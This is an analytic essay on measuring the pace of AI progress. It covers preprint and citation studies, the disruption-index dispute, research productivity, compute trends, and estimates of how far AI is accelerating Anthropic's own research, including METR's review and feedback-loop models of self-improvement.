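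Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. A company's average success rate would therefore rise if it gave its agents more monitoring and less programming, and fall if it gave them harder work each month, even if the model did not change.

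## Papers, researchers and citations as measures of pace

Databases of research papers date every item and include work that people later forgot, so they provide a record of AI that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. They also remain useful after a test becomes too easy to measure further progress. Papers list their sources, so a researcher can trace which older works a new one built on and which it replaced. But few papers are breakthroughs, and companies keep some of their most valuable work unpublished.

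### Preprints by the hour

arXiv is a free online archive of preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for a journal or conference to review them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, collected about 117,000 AI preprints from 1993 to 2019 and calculated the average time between one and the next. In 1994 a new one appeared about every 39 hours. By 2019 the interval was 0.262 hours, or 16 minutes, which is 3.8 preprints an hour and 148 times the 1994 rate.

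Although the archive records submissions to the second, the mean gap between consecutive preprints is just another way of expressing the annual count. The gaps add up to the time between the year's first and last preprints, however unevenly the others arrive, so the mean gap is about 8,760 hours divided by the number of preprints. For 33,396 preprints, that is about 0.262 hours.

Tang and colleagues also looked at high-impact preprints, which they defined as the most-cited 20%. The average interval between these fell from 67 days in 1994 to under ten hours from 2015 onwards. The number of preprints in the top 20% grows with the total, even if average quality falls, so the shorter interval doesn't show that important work now arrives over 150 times as often.

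Much of the 148-fold increase probably comes from more AI researchers posting their papers on arXiv, which began in 1991 as a service for physicists and had few AI users in 1994. A 148-fold increase in 25 years means doubling every 3.5 years, whereas Douglas and Verstyuk found that the number of AI papers doubles about every ten years. At that rate, the field's output would have grown only 5.7-fold, and wider use of arXiv would account for the remaining factor of about 26. This split is rough because the ten-year doubling is an average over many decades, and AI research probably grew faster than that in the 2010s.

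The count of researchers has the same weakness. Tang and colleagues found 46,097 new authors in 2019, or more than five an hour, but they counted an author as new the first time that person appeared in their set of preprints. A professor with thirty years of journal articles would count as new when their first preprint appeared in the set. A count of authors also doesn't measure research productivity.

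*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.18 million English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, or about 200,000 a year on average. By 2025 more than 55% of new papers were about AI. At the average yearly total, that would be about 110,000 AI papers in 2025, or more than twelve an hour. The real number is almost certainly higher, since the field has grown. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 3.8 an hour in 2019, because it includes papers that never appeared on arXiv.

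### The first citation

Tang and colleagues also measured the average time between a preprint's release and its first citation. It was about 1.5 years for preprints from 2000 to 2007, about a year for those from 2008 to 2013, and roughly 0.2 years, or ten weeks, for those from 2019. This delay comes closer to measuring pace than a count does, because a citation shows that somebody has read the work and responded to it.

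The 2019 figure is too low, however, because the team downloaded the preprints in February 2020. A preprint from December 2019 could enter the average only if somebody cited it within months, while one from 2005 had many years to receive its first citation. The latest figures therefore exclude preprints that were slow to be cited.

Preprints also make citations appear sooner without anyone working faster. Suppose a researcher reads a paper in January, finishes a response in April and publishes it in a journal the following March. The first citation comes after 14 months. If the researcher posts the response as a preprint in April, the citation comes after three months. The preprint lets other researchers see the ideas sooner, which matters for the pace of a field, but the research takes just as long.

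### New words after each breakthrough

Lu and colleagues tried to count ideas rather than papers. They treated a noun in a title or abstract as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. A noun counted as new the first time it met this test and as dead after failing it for three consecutive years, though it could return later.

The share of new nouns rose sharply after 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, and again after the Transformer appeared in 2017. Each rise then faded. The second rise was larger in AI than the first, while new nouns in the rest of computer science fell below their pre-2012 level. This pattern looks more like two waves, five years apart, than a steady flow of ideas every six to twelve months or continuous acceleration.

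Attention also narrowed. Here the team used a different measure, the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract, and calculated how unequally papers were spread over keywords with the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword appears in the same number of papers and approaches 1 if a single keyword accounts for nearly all of them. It stayed flat until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025.

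A small example shows the scale of this change. If a field had four keywords that appeared in 3, 3, 5 and 9 papers, the coefficient would be 0.25. If one paper switched from a rare keyword to the most common one, making the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 10, it would be about 0.33. Larger collections of text can look more unequal simply because the gap between the counts of common and rare words can be larger. That is unlikely to be the main cause here, because computer science also grew a great deal before 2017 without a similar rise.

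Researchers also moved into AI. Lu and colleagues assigned each active researcher to AI, systems or theory each year, according to where most of that person's papers from the year belonged. They found 918,862 switches between the three fields, about 54% of them into AI. They describe the typical migrant as mid-career, but this seems to be a mistake. The probability of moving into AI peaked 31.8 years after a researcher's first publication, when most people are nearer retirement than the middle of their careers.

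The study's evidence from peer review is weaker. Across 73,089 reviews, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5 between 2017 and 2025, which would fit a field with so many papers that reviewers have to judge work outside their expertise. But the early reviews come from a single conference, and the data for most other venues start in 2023 or later, so the fall may be partly due to the change in which conferences are covered.

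### Whether breakthroughs use up variety

Lu and colleagues conclude that bigger breakthroughs are exhausted faster. New ideas often combine old ones, so when researchers converge on one successful design, they abandon ideas that could have been combined in other ways. A field with 100 active ideas has 4,950 possible pairs, while a field with 50 has only 1,225, about a quarter as many.

Their main evidence is the number of active nouns, meaning all those that have ever passed the test and are not currently dead. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this number for each of three periods: before 2012, 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. The curve is

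*n* + *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))),

where *n* is the starting level, *K* is the total rise, *r* is the speed of growth and *m* is the year of fastest growth. From a later year *s*, the fitted number also shrinks by a factor of e^(−*d*(*t* − *s*)), where *d* is the rate of decline. The drop below the S-curve was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer.

That makes six adjustable numbers for each period, and 2012 to 2017 contains only six years. A curve that flexible can fit almost any six points, so a good fit is no evidence for the theory. The evidence for the latest years is even weaker, because a noun from 2024 counts only if ten papers from 2025 also use it. The team took its data in December 2025, when the database probably still lacked many of that year's papers, so an apparent shortage of new ideas in 2024 could disappear once those papers are added. Lu and colleagues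 say the data since 2022 are too thin for a definitive claim about large language models.

Nouns are also a doubtful measure of ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words in computer science long before 2017, so the most important idea of that year would hardly show up under its own name. "COVID" would almost certainly count as a new idea of 2020. The team got similar results with phrases instead of single nouns, which helps with cases like "attention mechanism" but not with fashionable names for old methods.

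The ten-paper threshold becomes easier to reach as a field grows. A noun that appears in one paper in 20,000 turns up in five papers a year if the field publishes 100,000, and in twenty if it publishes 400,000. It counts as an "idea" only in the second case, although the share of papers using it is the same. A surge in publishing after a breakthrough would therefore raise the count of new ideas by itself, and the effect would fade once most of the rare words had crossed the threshold.

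Even if variety has narrowed, the field need not slow down. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient. If the Transformer is worth as much as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, thousands of researchers were right to work on it. But Lu and colleagues are concerned about how a design's success affects the development of its successor.

The number of researchers working on alternatives to a field's leading design can grow even as their share of the field falls. If 10% of 1,000 researchers work on alternatives, and later 5% of 10,000 do, the share halves but the number rises from 100 to 500. The Gini coefficient measures only the shares. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades, so a successor may not need many researchers to survive, provided they can find money and get their papers accepted.

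The dates of breakthroughs are a more direct test. If each breakthrough left fewer to find, the gaps between them should lengthen. Lu and colleagues name three: AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer in 2017 and the wave of large language models, which they date from 2022. Both gaps are five years, which doesn't support the theory, but two gaps are far too few to refute it.

The team's check on a second field, structural biology, also gives mixed support. New nouns rose and fell after electron microscopy of frozen molecules matured in the 2010s, and again, more weakly, after DeepMind's AlphaFold began predicting protein structures in 2018. But AlphaFold also revived research topics that had nearly died out, because it solved structures that earlier methods could not, so a breakthrough can evidently restore variety as well as reduce it.

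### The disruption index

Citations can also show whether a paper displaced the work it built on. If later researchers cite a paper without its sources, they probably regard those sources as superseded. If they cite both, the paper probably extended the older work. The disruption index turns this into a number:

(*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*).

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources, and *R* is the number that cite at least one source but not the paper. Researchers usually count citations over five years. The index runs from −1, when later papers always cite the paper together with its sources, to 1, when they cite the paper and never its sources.

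Suppose 60 later papers cite only the paper, 30 cite it along with its sources, and 10 cite only the sources. The index is (60 − 30)/(60 + 30 + 10), or 0.3. If one of the sources is so famous that 910 papers, rather than 10, cite only the sources, the index falls to 30/1,000, or 0.03, although citations to the paper itself are unchanged. A good survey article can also score high without containing any new ideas, because later writers may cite it instead of the thirty papers it summarises.

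In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated the index for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported in *Nature* that the average had fallen since the middle of the twentieth century. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says in its summary of the finding that breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of the literature. The number of breakthroughs could still be rising if the literature is growing faster.

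### The dispute over missing references

A paper with no recorded sources has no *B* and no *R*, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that such papers produced most of the decline. If 20% of old papers lack references and the rest average 0.02, the overall average is about 0.22. If only 5% of recent papers lack them, the average is about 0.07, a fall of two-thirds with no change in the science itself.

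A software fault had made the problem hard to see by leaving the 972,161 papers with the maximum score out of the published charts, although they were still in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline in papers almost vanished and the decline in patents shrank. They also inspected a random sample of 100 papers that another large database listed without references, and 93 did have references in the original document. As with the other databases, they found no decline in 1.68 million computer-science papers from 1970 to 2010 once they left out those with the maximum score.

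Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the real problem was the critics' main database. At least a fifth of the entries they could check were non-research works such as editorials, obituaries, reviews and children's books, including the *Captain Underpants* series. Such works properly have no references. About 23% of the critics' entries had the maximum score, compared with 4.3% in the database the 2023 study used.

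The reply also reports that the original data still show a decline after the critics' statistical correction. The table shows how much the average index fell in each dataset, with and without a correction for entries that have no references.

| Data | Period | Fall without correction | Fall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, critics' database | 1944–2011 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Papers, original database | 1945–2010 | – | 0.08 |
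| Patents | 1980–2010 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

These figures partly support both sides. Correcting for missing references removes three-quarters of the fall in the critics' papers and more than half of the fall in patents. The remaining decline is statistically significant, but that is weak evidence on its own, because with tens of millions of papers even a trivial change would be significant. Park and colleagues also compare the 0.08 to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's.

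*Nature* published the criticism and the reply on 12 August 2026. The critics had softened their title to say only that data faults "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work, went further in a press release, claiming that almost the entire decline disappears. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, added that this did not mean science was becoming more groundbreaking.

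Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, raise the separate problem that papers now cite more sources than they used to. A longer reference list makes it more likely that a later paper will share at least one source with the paper it cites, which moves the later paper from *F* to *B* and lowers the index. Park and colleagues answer that several studies have allowed for this and still found a decline.

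The dispute settles little about AI. The main comparisons stop around 2010, before deep learning took off, and nobody can yet fully score a paper from 2022 or later, because the measure uses a five-year citation window. Park and colleagues themselves cite studies that found rising disruptiveness in AI, and they consider such a rise normal for a young or rapidly changing field. AI may therefore be an exception even if science as a whole has become less disruptive.

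### Why large fields change slowly

A field may replace its central works more slowly as it grows. Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). In fields that published more papers each year, citations went disproportionately to already famous works, and the list of most-cited works changed less from year to year.

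Chu and Evans suggest that readers are overwhelmed. A researcher who reads 200 papers a year covers a tenth of a field that publishes 2,000, but only a thousandth of one that publishes 200,000. Researchers in the larger field have read few of the same papers apart from the famous ones, so they interpret new work by relating it to those and can easily overlook a paper that doesn't fit. Too many new ideas at once may also divide readers' attention so much that none becomes established.

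If this applies to AI, more papers could mean fewer changes of direction, but the evidence is mixed. Lu and colleagues, including Evans, found that citations in computer science became more unequal after 2017, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before easing slightly. They also found that the original AlexNet and Transformer papers each reached a peak share of citations and then declined, whereas papers in an entrenched canon should keep their share. AlexNet's share fell partly because better image networks replaced it. The Transformer is still the basis of most frontier models, and its share may have fallen because many researchers no longer see a need to cite it.

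## How much of the pace comes from more people, more computing and AI itself

A growing field can produce breakthroughs more often even if each researcher achieves less. Suppose 100 researchers make one breakthrough every five years, so each breakthrough takes 500 person-years. Later, the field has 10,000 researchers and makes one every six months. Breakthroughs now come ten times as often, but each takes 5,000 person-years, so the average researcher is a tenth as productive. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how this happens in technology generally. More people work in parallel, and shared methods save them from repeating one another's work. Together, these gains can outweigh the rising effort each improvement takes.

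### Progress per researcher

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers equals research and development (R&D) spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so it also covers equipment and support staff.

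Their best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year with continuous compounding. The effective number of researchers behind that growth rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

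The result depends on measuring growth in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, so doubling the count meant adding 2,300 more, while by 2014 it meant adding billions. If productivity is measured instead as transistors added per researcher, it rose enormously over the same years.

The hardest part of the calculation for AI is counting the researchers. There seems to be no census of the field in the 1960s. The 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists in or near AI had 67 respondents, so 1,000 is a generous guess for the whole field around 1960. Tang and colleagues found that 46,097 people posted their first AI preprint in 2019 alone. On these figures, the field grew at least 46-fold.

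By the most generous lists, new ideas came every 6.7 months from 1956 to 1961 and every 3.7 months from 2022 to 2025, or 1.8 times as often. Ideas per researcher therefore fell about 25-fold, or roughly 5% a year, which is not far from the decline in chips. By a stricter standard, large ideas came no more often recently than in the early years, so ideas per researcher fell 46-fold, as much as the number of researchers grew.

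These figures are very rough. The recent list covers only methods for language models, but even if a complete list were five times as long, there would still be a fivefold fall. Many preprint authors are students, or doctors and physicists who work on AI on the side. Companies also hide their methods from one another, so several teams may independently find the same method, which a list counts only once. This duplication lowers productivity per researcher even if ideas are no harder to find.

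Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown much faster than in the field as a whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If staff grow 2.5-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency improves at a constant rate, research productivity by Bloom's definition falls 60% a year. This exaggerates the decline, because the totals include sales and support staff and the companies also build on outsiders' work. But a company that has to more than double its staff every year to keep the same pace can't do so for long.

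### Computing power

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated how many operations it took to train well-known machine-learning systems since the 1950s. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The earlier figure is based on only about twenty systems from almost six decades and has an uncertainty range of roughly 17 to 29 months, so the data can't distinguish it from the 18 months that is also quoted. With either figure, the doubling time fell to about a third of what it had been.

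This early growth doesn't necessarily contradict Moravec's estimate that AI programs had no more computing power in 1990 than in 1960, because he was estimating the speed of the computer that a typical AI program ran on. Sevilla and colleagues instead counted all the operations in a training run, which can last for weeks, and they selected systems that had become well known.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that Sevilla directs, has since estimated that training compute for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five to six months. The supply of chips grows more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate of 3.3-fold a year, a doubling every seven months. If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, their share of the world's AI chips rises by about 36% a year, or tenfold in seven and a half years.

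Companies still have some room to increase that share. According to an estimate in the same paper, OpenAI used only about 10% of its R&D computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. But researchers find better methods through experiments, so a company that moves chips from experiments to final runs gets a stronger model now but fewer new ideas later.

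More computing power can speed up gains in performance without any new invention. If methods never change and every doubling of compute adds the same number of points to a model's score, cutting the doubling time from 20 months to six makes the score rise 3.3 times as fast. If better methods also triple efficiency every year, which is worth 1.6 doublings of compute, the same cut raises the total from 2.2 doublings a year to 3.6. Progress is then 64% faster, although researchers are inventing at the same rate as before. Douglas and Verstyuk explain the recent speed-up of benchmarks in a similar way.

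Computing power doesn't seem to explain the latest change of pace, however. Epoch AI's independent study *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Training compute had already been growing at about its current rate for more than a decade, so a new method is the more likely cause.

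### Anthropic's figures on its own research

AI might also be speeding up its own development. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude takes the main role while people supervise. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and the research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

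Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so the index relies partly on Claude's judgement of its own contribution. Claude's share of the work is also not a measure of how much faster the work gets done. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long as before, a speedup of about 1.35 times. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise and correct Claude.

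Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on testing and safety released with the model that month, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. But according to Zvi, it put the speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more.

Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this implies each researcher achieves more than twice as much, under any of the standard economic models he tried. If output depends equally on code and on everything else, as the product of their square roots, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output even if nothing else improves.

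Kwa had to assume that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the gain in output is exactly twofold. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Demirer and colleagues also found that code grew much faster than finished software, though they studied public projects rather than research.

Surveys of staff are even harder to interpret. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 report on the risk that AI might automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey gave little evidence about that risk, because it had few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from the models in question was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

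People are often wrong about how much AI helps them. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, which allowed AI on some tasks and not on others, AI slowed experienced programmers by 19%. Yet they estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Programmers who had taken part in the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect.

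The second experiment probably underestimates the benefit. Programmers who rely heavily on AI lose the most by working without it, so they can stay out of the study or withhold the tasks where AI helps most. METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher for the people and tasks the study missed. The experiment was independent of the AI companies, but its subjects were open-source programmers, and Anthropic's researchers use stronger models and have far more computing power.

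### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In a report of 5 November 2026, most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the report for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, headcounts, training compute and Anthropic's own estimates of its progress.

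The estimate of 1.9 from Anthropic's benchmark index supports this conclusion, but other reasonable methods of analysis gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute kept growing, though, so it still accounts for part of Anthropic's pace. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

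AI mainly helps by assisting human researchers. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. Staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that these ratings came from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system. They therefore have the weaknesses of any survey.

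METR was partly independent of Anthropic. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it received free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic also supplied the data and decided what METR could publish, and METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

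Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster. That is plausible, and it implies that Anthropic has methods that its competitors lack and that no public list of new ideas includes. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

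### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

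In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also found that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

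By early November Anthropic had changed its wording. In its S-1, the US filing required before a company first sells shares to the public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra quotes this phrase but believes Anthropic had already met the threshold. She is interpreting public evidence, as she did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted report. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

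A company about to sell shares has reasons to favor either a higher or a lower estimate of progress. Faster progress makes its products sound more valuable, but crossing a safety threshold invites questions about whether it should continue. The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.9 from 2, a tiny difference compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

Cotra also estimated how much AI must be helping each researcher if progress has doubled. If better methods and training compute each account for half of overall progress, and compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Cotra puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, or 2 to 3 after allowing for doubt about the size and cause of the speedup.

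Finding better methods takes both people's work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power for experiments grows as before, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast, which is her range, requires 4 to 9 times as much research work. She raises the estimate to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new idea then takes more work.

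That figure is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, which Cotra finds surprising. The agreement is less impressive because the assumptions are uncertain. If research work had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold increase in discovery would need 4.8 times the work, and with an exponent of 0.3 it would need 39 times. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt to measure how well researchers and computing power for experiments can replace each other.

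Cotra's larger concern is that the gains could compound, with faster research producing better models that speed up research further. An extrapolation she calls naive has this leading to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

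### How strong the feedback loop is

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues show why this might not happen, even if AI did all the research. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, smarter machines may only keep progress from slowing down.

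They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. It depends on a loop in which better methods make models more capable, and more capable models help find better methods. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

- how much methods improve, in the long run, for each 1% increase in research effort;
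- how much research effort rises for each 1% increase in the models' capability;
- how much capability rises for each 1% improvement in methods.

With a strength of 0.6, for example, an improvement worth 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on. The total approaches 1%/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5%. With a strength above 1, each round is larger than the last, so the acceleration sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loop reaches a strength of 1 if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by 15%. From the gains engineers have reported since the launch of coding agents, they estimated that each point actually raises it by about 9%. The index rises about 15 points a year, so reaching a strength of 1 would require research productivity to multiply by about eight every year. At 9% a point, it would multiply by only 3.6.

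They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the return is rising. They published it in September, before METR's report, but the newer self-reports don't obviously change the result. At its usual rate, the index would have risen about 25 points in the twenty months after the first coding agents appeared in early 2025. If a 12-fold gain built up over that time, it works out at 10% a point. The gain per point was smaller if Anthropic's models improved faster than the usual rate.

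Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues, so his estimate is not an independent test of their theory.

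The table compares their estimates. The last column shows how much a loop of constant strength would eventually multiply the rate of progress if the number of people and the amount of computing power kept growing as before.

| Estimate | Strength of the loop | Eventual effect on the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, ten times too weak | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| Naam, five times too weak | 0.2 | 1.25 times |
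| Cunningham and colleagues | about 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| Self-sustaining | 1 or more | No fixed limit |

A doubling of the pace therefore doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. By METR's central estimate, AI raised Anthropic's rate of progress from about 1.2 times the earlier rate to 2 times, a factor of 1.67. In the model, a loop with a strength of 0.4 would eventually have that effect. If the true acceleration was 1.3, the strength would be just under 0.2, which fits Naam's estimate. If it was 3, the strength would be a little over 0.5. All these strengths could be too low, because a loop takes time to have its full effect and Anthropic's agents had been useful for only about a year.

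The strength of the loop can also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total computing needs fall from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency nearly doubles, but improving the same process further would save at most another 0.5 units. Progress would then slow again unless AI could also improve the other process.
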